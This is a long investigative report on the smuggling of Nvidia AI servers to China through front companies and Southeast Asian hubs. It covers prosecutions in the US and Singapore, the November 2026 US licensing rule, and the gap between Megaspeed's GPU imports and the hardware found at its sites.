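Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Chinese data-centre company, allegedly organised the inspection. On 27 May, with agents watching on cameras, the customers' team opened the SANDKYAN boxes. The ring had made the hardware so hard to recognise that the team had to check it against photographs showing the Nvidia labels. The $1 million then arrived in a government-controlled account. When three lorries came for the goods the next day, BIS detained them.

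Much of the other evidence came from phones. Agents searched ALX's offices and seized phones containing messages about shipping chips to China through Malaysia. US officers stopped Kelly at Newark airport when he arrived from Rome on 13 February 2026, and kept his phone and laptop. The phone contained a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership". Zheng had once assured Kelly that "no one can hold it as evidence" against them, referring to their discussions.

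| Case | Where the record became false | What exposed it | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford | The sale to a front company, and the export papers | Not explained; agents stopped the last two exports | Indictment in November 2025; in May 2026 the government was seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s |
| Hao Global | Hsu's statements to Lenovo, then labels and export papers | A stopped shipment in February 2025 and a tip in May | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty, and the judge postponed their trial in June 2026 |
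| ALX | The destination on the export papers | Shipping and payment records, then phones | Arrests in August 2025, with arraignment set for that September |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | The end-user certificates given to the seller | The seller's doubts, an anonymous tip and Kelly's phone | Arrests in March 2026; formal charges due by June |
| EarthMade | Documents naming false users and destinations | Not explained | Lui's arrest on 1 October 2026 |

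No published account describes an investigation that began with a serial number. Investigators mostly learned about the people before the hardware. The table is therefore more likely to include schemes that many people knew about or that somebody put in writing than schemes run by a small group that kept quiet. Grunewald pointed out that the Houston informant came forward without a reward, and supports a bill in Congress to encourage whistleblowers. Rewards could encourage reports from warehouse workers and junior sales staff, who see more of the hardware than BIS does.

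The cases also took a long time. BIS had the tip about English for two years before anyone was arrested, and Lui's alleged exports ended in 2024. An FBI official thanks private-sector partners in the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), so a supplier or a bank may have helped with that case, but nobody has said which.

The Houston ring also kept operating after one of its shipments was stopped in Atlanta. Hsu found a new route within months. The agents may have left Hsu free so they could learn who else was involved, but more boards left through New York in the meantime.

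### The cases in court

Hsu faces up to ten years in prison, and his sentencing was set for 18 February 2026. Gong faces up to ten years if convicted and Yuan up to twenty. President Trump complicated their trial by saying, on the day in December 2025 when prosecutors announced the case, that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. Many of the smuggled chips were H200s.

In early June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered the Justice Department to give the defence unpublished White House communications about the change of policy. He had indicated that he might otherwise dismiss the case, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Prosecutors argued that the communications were privileged. On 15 June Hoyt withdrew the demand and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).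 Permission to sell to approved customers in 2026 does not make an unlicensed export in 2024 legal, but it may make it harder for prosecutors to persuade a jury that the export was a serious threat.

That order concerned what prosecutors had to hand over. In December 2026, EconoTimes reviewed five prosecutions, including the Supermicro, Tampa, Los Angeles and Houston cases, and mentioned a different kind of ruling in one of them, a "decision excluding key evidence". It does not identify the case, the evidence or the judge's reasons, so it is impossible to tell how much the ruling damaged the prosecution. Losing the contents of a phone would do the most damage to a case, because bank and shipping records can show where servers and money went but are much weaker evidence of what a defendant knew.

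In one message, English wrote that his only condition was that nothing illegal was going on, and that he wanted this in writing. He also said the GPUs were "like gold" and worried about losing his partnership with the seller. His lawyers could argue that he was an honest businessman asking for reassurance. Prosecutors could answer that he saw the risk and then signed two certificates for Thai companies anyway.

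### Was the first sale honest?

A server can end up in China because a buyer lied to the first seller or because someone diverted it after an honest sale, and different measures would prevent each.

Hsu lied to Lenovo before it had shipped anything, and English allegedly did the same to his seller, so both sellers could still have refused to hand over the hardware. Better checks at that point cost little compared with an investigation. The seller can call the user on a number it found itself rather than one the buyer supplied. It can also ask about the building and its power supply. Sellers could also warn each other about buyers they have refused, although they would need to avoid breaking competition law or blacklisting people on a rumour.

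None of this would have helped the companies that supplied Bitworks, if OODA Loop is right that its purchases were legal. A dealer that says it is buying for resale is telling the truth. The record becomes inaccurate at the next sale, which doesn't involve the original supplier. Suppliers could require dealers to report each customer's name and the serial numbers it received, then contact a few customers at random. A dishonest dealer could lie in these reports too, but it would have to lie about particular units, and the false report would still be on file if one of them turned up in China.

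It is less clear whether ALX and EarthMade deceived their suppliers. Prosecutors say both used false export information, but a company that lies on an export form may have told its supplier either the truth or the same lie. If the suppliers thought the servers were staying in America, their export checks would not have flagged the sales.

None of the five cases involves a company that bought servers for its own data centre, ran them for a year and then sold them to China, but this does not show that such sales are rare. Prosecutors have to show that a defendant knew what was happening, and a plan made before the purchase tends to leave evidence such as messages, forged certificates and invented customers. An owner who decides to sell later can leave much less evidence. Only records that continue after installation, or a repeat inspection, would be likely to reveal that the servers were gone.

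The November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand blocks the simplest version of this scheme. But its exemption for buyers with American headquarters could still help smugglers, since Janford, Hao Global, ALX, EarthMade and English's distributor were all American companies. For example, a front company in Tampa could claim that it was sending servers to its own new data centre in Malaysia. The rule's effectiveness against such companies will depend on whether anyone checks that the headquarters and data centre are real.

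## Why do so many diverted shipments pass through Southeast Asia?

All five of the American front-company cases involve Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, and Taiwanese prosecutors say 50 of Flying Tiger's servers reached China through Indonesia. Legitimate trade uses the same routes. Companies in the region had good reasons to buy thousands of AI servers, its ports handle a lot of cargo bound for elsewhere, and until November 2026 most buyers there needed no American licence.

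Southeast Asia may be overrepresented in these cases because American officials have paid it particular attention since at least 2024. The Keelung and Houston cases also involve Japan, Hong Kong and Canada.

### A route that looks like ordinary business

Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Data centres and cloud computing brought in RM123.5 billion (roughly US$30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026 alone, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). An order of 1,000 AI servers at $280,000 each would be worth less than 0.3% of the US$100 billion, so it would not seem too big for Malaysia even if it were far too big for the company that placed it.

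Much of this growth is in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Singapore approved almost no new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because they use a lot of land and electricity, so many companies with offices in Singapore built in Johor instead. A supplier would therefore expect honest customers to place orders that are invoiced in Singapore and delivered to Malaysia.

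Re-export is also a big business in Singapore. In its free-trade zones, traders can land goods, store them and ship them on without paying import taxes. Singapore charges a 9% sales tax on most imports, so a trader who moves $10 million worth of servers through a zone does not have to pay $900,000 and claim it back. Malaysia has similar zones, including one at the port of Tanjung Pelepas in Johor. The zones also help smugglers, because changing a shipment's forwarder or destination is routine there.

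American law did little to interrupt this trade. The October 2023 rules extended licensing to Vietnam but not to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia. The main exception was the rule for Chinese-owned buyers, which took effect on 17 November 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The AI Diffusion Rule would have covered all four countries, but BIS never enforced it.

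From that date, the legality of a sale in Singapore could depend entirely on who the end user was. The supplier normally learned this from the buyer, and no official checked it before the servers left.

### The Singapore fraud case

On 26 February 2025, Singapore police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Prosecutors charged three of them the next day with defrauding server suppliers.

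Dell and Supermicro supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them to Malaysia, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). Officials thought the servers might contain Nvidia chips, but Shanmugam, the minister for law and home affairs, did not know how many servers there were or whether they had gone any further.

Tan (2026), in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*, wrote that the case came to light after an American investigation into DeepSeek. But Shanmugam said that the police had acted on an anonymous tip that did not come from any government, and that the case was unrelated to American export controls.

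Most of the charges concern three companies known together as the Aperia Group. Alan Wei was their chief executive, Jenny Lim their chief financial officer and Aaron Woon their head of sales. Between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Lim and Woon allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that one of the Aperia companies would be the end user of the servers, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). The early charge sheets, which Reuters quoted in ThePrint's *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*, allege a false promise not to transfer the servers to anyone except the authorised recipients.

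In November 2023, Li Ming, a Chinese national, allegedly told Supermicro that he was an employee of a company called Luxuriate Your Life, which would hold the servers and lease them to others. Police say he controlled the company. Leasing is a convenient explanation for a front company to give, because a leasing company has a reason to buy servers it will never use, and it may not yet have customers for the supplier to contact.

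The first alleged lies date from the month the licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers took effect. The timing might be a coincidence, but the requirement would have given the buyers a reason to hide the real user.

The table gives the charges and the sums in Singapore dollars (S$1.29 was worth about US$1 in November 2026).

| Accused | Charges | Alleged proceeds or goods |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering | About S$38 million towards a S$55 million house, and S$3.2 million in bank accounts |
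| Jenny Lim | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering | About S$1 million in a bank account |
| Aaron Woon | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering | About S$1 million in a bank account |
| Li Ming | 2 of fraud, 1 of fraudulent trading, 2 lesser charges | No sum published |
| Three Aperia companies | 8 of fraud between them | No sum published |
| Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud | No sum published |
| Shi Bingzhe | 41 of acquiring the benefits of crime | 917 servers |
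| Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Charged over the same purchases as Shi | The same 917 servers |

Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison, and each laundering charge up to 10. Police have barred the sale of Wei's house and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. The Edge Singapore reported in July 2026 that prosecutors had not accused Nvidia, Dell, Supermicro or Asus of wrongdoing.

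Wei and the Aperia companies will contest all the charges. In a statement quoted in *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026), their lawyers asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account and said that the sales had to comply with the rules of several countries. This would be a better defence to a charge of breaking export law than to fraud. The fraud charges depend on whether the defendants lied about who would use the servers, and changes in the regulations don't affect that. But confusion about the rules might help the lawyers argue that a wrong statement was not dishonest.

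### The 917 servers

Shi was charged on 13 November 2026. He was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial when the two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Police say he had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers came from Aperia's fraud.

These sales could be powerful evidence against Aperia, since it would be hard to claim to be the end user of servers while selling them about 22 at a time. According to *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case* (Boult, 2026), the sales took place between May 2024 and February 2025, within the period of the alleged false statements. Prosecutors will still need to connect the servers Aperia sold to the ones it had promised to keep. Matching serial numbers on the suppliers' invoices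 and Aperia's own would do this easily. If Aperia's invoices give only quantities, its lawyers could argue that it sold some servers and kept others.

Boult puts the value of the 917 servers at more than US$100 million. If the total is close to that, they cost about $109,000 each, much less than the $266,000 to $281,000 per server in the Atlanta and Los Angeles cases. Either the total is well over $100 million, or many of the servers contained older or fewer chips. In 2025, Fortune valued the transactions in the original charges at around $390 million, enough for about 1,400 servers at the Atlanta and Los Angeles prices. The authorities have not published the number of servers in the whole case.

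By mid-November 2026, Singapore had charged five people and six companies. The court scheduled pre-trial conferences for Wei and the Aperia companies in August, but there has been no verdict on any of the charges.

### Where did the servers go after Malaysia?

Shanmugam said in March 2025, "We have no visibility beyond our borders," and he asked Malaysia and the United States for information. Malaysia's trade ministry was already looking into the matter, according to The Star's *Miti investigating allegation Nvidia's AI chips moved to Malaysia from Singapore* (2025).

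Twenty months later, the Singapore government still could not say where the servers had ended up. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes the wider police investigation, which also covers Megaspeed. It says that companies under investigation bought the servers and exported them to Malaysia "without entering the Singapore market". Police suspected that the servers might then have gone elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations in Singapore. To find out, they needed records from the origin and destination countries.

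The police wanted information from Supermicro in particular, but the ministry says the company gave limited co-operation. Singapore asked the American authorities for help in July 2025 and has repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times since that September. It says it has received little help.

The ministry does not say what it asked Supermicro for. A list of serial numbers would probably be the most useful thing it could provide, because Malaysian officers could use it to look for particular machines in Johor. Supermicro was under investigation in the United States for part of this time, so its lawyers may have been reluctant to give documents to a foreign police force. American agencies may also have wanted to protect their own cases.

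Information has not flowed well from the United States to Singapore either. In April 2026, three weeks after prosecutors in New York unsealed the Supermicro indictment, a member of parliament asked whether anyone in Singapore was involved. Shanmugam answered that the United States had not approached Singapore to share any such information (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls*, 2026). The two governments discussed Megaspeed at a senior level in Washington in November and agreed to keep talking (Garekar, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, 2026).

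Prosecutors in Singapore can win the fraud case without finding the servers, because lying to Dell in Singapore is a crime there whether the servers are in Johor, Shenzhen or elsewhere. A conviction therefore might not reveal where the servers are.

### What do the hub governments record?

Malaysia has gone further than its neighbours in controlling the chips themselves. In March 2025, Zafrul Aziz, then its trade minister, said the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country. Fortune reported that he had set up a task force with the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, to tighten data centre rules.

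On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from the country, or moving them through it, needed a permit. It used a catch-all provision in the Strategic Trade Act 2010 that covers goods not on the country's control list. The provision requires a company to notify the authorities at least 30 days before a shipment if it knows or reasonably suspects that somebody will misuse the goods.

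The permit gives Malaysian officers their own grounds to stop a shipment, so they do not have to enforce American law. It does less to protect the chain of custody. It applies to shipments leaving or crossing the country, so a server that changes hands inside Malaysia does not need a permit. The announcement did not require exporters to provide serial numbers. Smugglers who mislabel servers, as the Houston ring allegedly did by describing them as "adapters", are also unlikely to apply for a permit.

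In November 2026, Malaysia was considering a law that would let the government monitor data centres in the country and their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). This would help trace missing GPUs only if inspectors recorded serial numbers and came back to check them, since an operator could replace H100s with cheaper GPUs without changing the total number of GPUs.

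Singapore has relied on its existing laws. Its customs service has been investigating possible offences under the Customs Act and the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act, as well as fraud. Shanmugam said in 2025 that the country's laws were adequate, though he did not rule out changing them. A Singapore customs declaration, like an American one, does not normally list serial numbers, so it can reveal a false destination but can't identify the individual servers shipped.

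Thailand has had a law on trade in goods related to weapons of mass destruction since 2019, but neither Thailand nor Indonesia appears to have introduced a permit specifically for AI chips. Both have smaller data-centre markets than Malaysia, but they may become more attractive to smugglers if Malaysia's controls begin to work.

### The American rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 affects the region in two ways. It requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also limits the renting of computing to Chinese companies, a control that depends on who will use the chips and covers data centres "wherever located".

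The Bureau of Industry and Security writes in the summary of its rule that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and later calls the risk "unacceptable". The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

American-owned companies are exempt only from the five-country requirement. The exporter, re-exporter or transferor has to report such a shipment, as Morrison Foerster explains, and an American cloud company in Johor still needs to know who its customers are. The table shows how this works for shipments of H100 servers that exceed the computing threshold.

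| Destination and users | Before 19 November 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company's data centre in Malaysia, for local customers | No licence | Licence |
| An American company's data centre in Malaysia, for American customers | No licence | No licence, but the sender must report it |
| The same American data centre, for Chinese customers | Disputed | Licence |
| A French company's data centre in France, for French customers | No licence | No licence |
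| A Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia | Licence | Licence |

The third row is disputed because companies generally thought they could rent computing to Chinese customers without a licence. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of such past arrangements "contestable". An operator that thought it was acting legally in 2025 may therefore have to worry about its past customers as well as its future ones.

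BIS will review applications under the data-centre control case by case, so the rule does not ban the business outright. But the control covers indirect as well as direct access. A Malaysian operator might rent 100 servers to a local cloud company, which rents them to a Singapore software company owned by a group in Shanghai. To follow the rule, the operator has to find out who its customer's customers are and who owns them.

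Because the threshold of about 760 H100s applies to each site or linked group of sites, a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites without exceeding it. Training one large model across those sites would be difficult because the chips have to exchange data very quickly. Running a finished model for customers would be much easier, since each site can answer different requests. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be important subjects for public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

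Licensing could also fix a weakness that the Singapore case exposed. Aperia allegedly bought from three competing suppliers, and each would have seen only its own orders. BIS will see applications for all three. If a company with room for 200 servers asks for 200 from each supplier, a licensing officer can add up the orders. The officer can also refuse to issue a licence without a list of serial numbers or permission to inspect the site later. The rule's summary does not mention serial numbers, so the benefit will depend largely on the conditions BIS attaches.

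### Reactions and objections

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators on 18 November to comply with the rule, AsiaOne reported. He also asked the United States to clarify how licensing would work and what the rule meant for services to third parties, and his government was investigating alleged re-exports, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). By 24 November, the government was preparing an advisory for operators after the United States targeted companies in Malaysia, according to Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). Singapore was reviewing the measures, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

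The most immediate objection to the rule is its economic cost. According to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026), the rule could expose weaknesses in Malaysia's data centre boom, especially in projects that depend on Chinese demand. The article noted that the industry already faced questions about financing and returns. The Korean outlet inews24 reported that Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia, told Bloomberg the rule would reduce demand for AI computing at existing and new data centres in the region. He expected Malaysia to suffer most, with effects on Thailand and Indonesia too.

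If a data centre in Johor was viable only because Chinese companies could rent chips there that they could not buy, the rule is working as intended when the project fails. The rule is harder to justify for operators with no Chinese customers, who must now wait for a licence while an American competitor nearby only has to send a report. A bank might reasonably prefer to lend to the American company, even if the Malaysian one has better records.

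The choice of countries is also debatable. Singapore and Malaysia appear in many of the known cases, but Brazil does not appear in the American and Taiwanese prosecutions, and the rule's summary gives no diversion figures for any of the five countries. BIS may have intelligence that it has not published. Japan, which eight of Flying Tiger's servers allegedly passed through on their way to China, is not on the list. Shanmugam said in 2025 that the trade runs through a chain of countries, not just one. A smuggler can form a company in a new country in a few weeks, so any list is likely to be somewhat out of date.

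CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that BIS issued the 132-page rule without first asking for public comments. It acted under political pressure. The Commerce Department was rushing to look tough after reports that BIS had ignored smuggling, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. BIS still has to process the licence applications and check the reports.

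BIS also has to send people to inspect the servers, and this may be the most serious practical problem. It has long had only a handful of officers stationed abroad, and they need the company's co-operation and usually the host government's. The June 2025 check at Megaspeed, for example, was voluntary. Licence conditions could oblige more companies to accept such visits, but BIS would still need enough officers to carry them out.

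BIS is therefore likely to depend on local governments. Under the rule, governments that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status under US export controls. BIS can also blacklist the companies involved. These penalties give Malaysia a strong incentive to pass its monitoring law. Singapore is in a more awkward position because it has charged 11 people and companies over the servers but says openly that it does not enforce other countries' export controls. Whether Washington sees this as tolerating evasion may depend on how much the two countries help each other's investigators.

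## Can the chips bought by a cloud company be accounted for?

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that the two governments are still discussing, is harder to judge than a front company because it runs a real business, renting out accelerators in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Customs records show that it imported about 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its launch in 2023 and November 2025, according to *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a summary of a December 2025 Bloomberg investigation. More than half were Blackwells, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand of them when they visited Megaspeed's data centres.

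This gap does not prove that Megaspeed sent anything to China, because different people compiled the totals in different ways, and nobody has published the serial numbers of the chips Megaspeed received or of those at its sites. Megaspeed, which faces no charges, says it obeys all applicable laws.

### A new company with billions to spend

Megaspeed began as the Singapore branch of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. In 2023, 7Road sold the branch to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Alice Huang, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). Huang, also known as Huang Le, became Megaspeed's best-known executive. She is not related to Jensen Huang. In November 2023, her company sold Megaspeed to a shell company owned by a Singaporean businessman. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia Cloud Partner.

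The licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers took effect that same month. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) pointed out that Megaspeed's later purchases would have been illegal without a licence if it had still been a Chinese subsidiary. Nvidia's compliance team looked into the company and concluded that its owner was headquartered outside China and that it had no Chinese shareholders.

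Reporters found reasons to doubt that this settled the matter. A human resources manager at the Singapore office told The New York Times that most of the directors were based in China and seldom visited, and that most of the clients were Chinese. The shell company's address belonged to an accounting firm whose staff did not know how to reach the shell company's owner. Someone who checked only the share register would have missed this evidence, though it does not prove that Megaspeed had its headquarters in China.

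The source of the money is also unclear. Megaspeed held $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 and went on to import hardware worth about 800 times that much. Cloud companies often borrow against their chips or take large deposits from customers, so this is possible without fraud. But if a Chinese customer paid for the chips in advance, investigators would want to know whether Megaspeed had bought them for itself or on that customer's behalf.

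Most of the purchases that The New York Times traced came from Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres is a subsidiary of Inspur, a large Chinese technology company that the United States put on its Entity List in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military. American companies need a licence to supply anyone on that list, but the listing did not cover Aivres, so it could buy Nvidia chips as freely as any other American company. Nvidia would therefore have depended on Aivres to learn who bought these servers.

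### How did anyone count the chips?

Four different counts are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Count | What it measures | Reported result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import records | Nvidia GPUs that entered Malaysia and Indonesia for Megaspeed | About 136,000, worth at least $4.6 billion | May count some units twice, and does not show where they went next |
| Nvidia's sales count | GPUs that server makers sold to Megaspeed | 50,000 too low, according to Bloomberg | Depends on what the server makers report, and under which customer names |
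| Nvidia's visits | Blackwells that its staff saw in data centres | A few thousand | Covers only the sites visited, on the day of the visit |
| Data-centre capacity | How many GPUs the known sites could run | Too few for the imports | Leaves out any site that Megaspeed has not disclosed |

The import total came from Big Trade Data, a commercial database of customs declarations. The New York Times published one declaration from another database, for $25.4 million worth of servers that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, imported from Aivres by air from Los Angeles on 27 June 2024. The published entry gives both companies' addresses, a product code, a server model and a description that mentions H800 accelerators, but no serial numbers.

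An analyst who knows only the value and the model must estimate the number of chips. This shipment would contain about 90 servers and 720 accelerators at $280,000 a server, or about 115 servers and 920 accelerators at $220,000. The importer's address doesn't show where the servers went either. Speedmatrix's address led to a dilapidated shopfront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign on it.

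Import totals for the same company can also differ between databases. For Megaspeed, The New York Times counted nearly $2 billion of equipment in more than 200 shipments between June 2024 and June 2025, while Bloomberg counted $4.6 billion up to November 2025. A large delivery that November explains about $800 million of the difference. The rest could be imports to Indonesia, imports under other company names or shipments that one database missed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts the total between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) gives a figure of $13.3 billion, but that is the value of Megaspeed's contracts and may include hardware that never arrived.

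Data-centre capacity offers a rough check that does not depend on customs forms. If each eight-GPU server draws 10 to 14 kilowatts, 136,000 GPUs would need 170 to 240 megawatts before cooling. American officials noticed that Megaspeed's imports exceeded the capacity of its disclosed data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. The sites Nvidia described to Washington also differed from those Megaspeed described publicly.

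Nvidia's sales count may be the most revealing of the four. Nvidia told American officials how many chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, but Bloomberg found that the figure was 50,000 too low, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. If Nvidia's inspectors used the same incomplete records, they could have found every chip listed and truthfully reported that none were missing, while tens of thousands of others were elsewhere.

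Many of the shipments went to Speedmatrix, so a search of the server makers' invoices for "Megaspeed" would have missed them, which is one possible cause of the shortfall. Jensen Huang told two House committees on 1 December 2026 that he did not know whether Megaspeed had any subsidiaries, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). His compliance staff may well have known, but Nvidia has not publicly explained the shortfall.

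### Could the gap have an innocent explanation?

Double counting is the easiest mistake to make. If Megaspeed imported a server into Malaysia and later moved it to Indonesia, the server would appear in both countries' records. A server that went abroad for repair and came back could appear twice in one country's records. But even if every Blackwell had been counted twice, there would still be more than 34,000, many times the few thousand Nvidia saw.

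Some chips could have been in transit. Malaysian records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Blackwell GB300s in November 2025, which Nvidia's staff could not have seen on an earlier visit. Without them, the records still show more than 50,000 Blackwells, most of which had arrived at least six months before Bloomberg published its findings.

Storage could explain much more. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. It may have bought early to beat the rule and stored the chips until its data centres were ready. At eight GPUs per server, 50,000 Blackwells would fill about 6,250 boxes, which would fit in a few large warehouses. Storing them would still have been expensive, because more than $1.5 billion worth of equipment would have sat idle.

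Nvidia said it had looked in warehouses too. One of its officials told Bloomberg that the company had confirmed the hardware there had not gone to China, but would not say whether the amount in storage matched the amount outstanding. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia said the GPUs its partners had shipped to Megaspeed were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again. Many could still be missing, since just 1% of the 136,000 GPUs is 1,360, or 170 servers.

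The remaining chips could have been running at sites Nvidia never visited. That many Blackwells would need at least 60 megawatts, so a landlord or power company should be able to confirm whether they were running. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators. Two of them told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment. The two operators may have known Megaspeed's servers under another tenant's name, since companies often sublet data-centre space. If not, Nvidia's list of sites was wrong as well as its list of chips.

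Storage and unvisited sites could therefore, in theory, account for the whole gap. The evidence that the chips went to China is also indirect. In a 2024 investor presentation, Megaspeed boasted of a very large cluster of Nvidia chips in an unnamed "specific area". A Chinese company with the same branding advertised jobs that involved working on restricted Nvidia GPUs and were located near a site in Shanghai. The adverts are weak evidence, because engineers in Shanghai can manage servers in Malaysia remotely. The unnamed location is stranger, since a company seeking investment would normally say where its biggest asset was.

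In late 2025, Bloomberg and The New York Times reported that there was no conclusive evidence of diversion. To learn more, investigators would need the serial numbers on every invoice from Aivres and other sellers to Megaspeed and its subsidiaries. They could then compare these with the ones at every site and warehouse, ideally on the same day. If they only counted boxes at one warehouse in October and another in December, Megaspeed could show them the same boxes twice.

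### The official chronology

The Commerce and Justice departments do not usually discuss open investigations, but they issued a joint statement on this one in November 2026 (Department of Justice, 2026). The table combines the dates in that statement with events from other reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation into possible export-control violations by Megaspeed |
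| September 2024 | A BIS official visits Megaspeed's data centre at Sedenak Tech Park in Johor and finds Nvidia equipment still in boxes |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS agents and Singapore officers carry out an end-use check and interview Alice Huang |
| After the June 2025 check | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
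| November 2025 | Megaspeed imports at least 17,544 GB300s |
| April 2026 | A Malaysian data centre removes Megaspeed |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed and another company, Swiftdata, to the Entity List |

The May 2025 request covered indirect sales, so investigators asked for the right list at least 18 months ago. It is unclear how complete Nvidia's answer was, or whether it included the count that was 50,000 too low.

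The boxes in Johor were an early warning sign, because a company can ship boxed servers elsewhere as soon as the inspectors leave. After the visit, American officials told Nvidia about their concerns, according to three people who spoke to The New York Times. Megaspeed made most of its purchases after the officials raised those concerns.

### When did Nvidia stop selling to Megaspeed?

Nvidia's explanations for its ban on Megaspeed are not fully consistent. Jensen Huang told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had become worried when it met resistance to inspecting boxed equipment. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on the no-ship list in June 2025 and told Huang afterwards, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Two days before speaking to the Senate, Huang had told the House committees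 that he did not know or recall why the sales had stopped.

Teter gave a different date, testifying on 2 December that he had directed Nvidia to block sales to Megaspeed in October 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). There may have been two steps, such as a first listing in June and a wider block in October that included Speedmatrix. Otherwise, either Teter's memory or the joint statement is wrong.

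The reason for the supposed ban is also in doubt. Around August 2026, according to a person familiar with the call, Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity around Alice Huang. But in October 2025, four months after the supposed ban, an Nvidia spokesman was still publicly defending Megaspeed. He said Nvidia staff had visited that week, found no evidence of diversion and seen "a small commercial cloud". By then the company had imported about 118,000 GPUs, according to the customs records, which would be too many for a small cloud.

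The spokesman's "no evidence" may have been literally true, since a refusal to open boxes does not prove diversion. But if Nvidia had already banned the company over that refusal, he left out something readers would have wanted to know.

Whichever date is right, the ban came before about $787 million worth of GB300s were delivered in November 2025. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter indicated that Nvidia may never have told its server makers about the ban, which is a likely reason it did not work. The seller, which reports do not identify, could also have been completing an old order.

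The GB300s should be among the easier chips to find. They would fill more than 240 racks, which need liquid cooling and about 30 megawatts of power. Few buildings in the region can provide both, so investigators could check each one, though this search won't find the chips if they are still in boxes.

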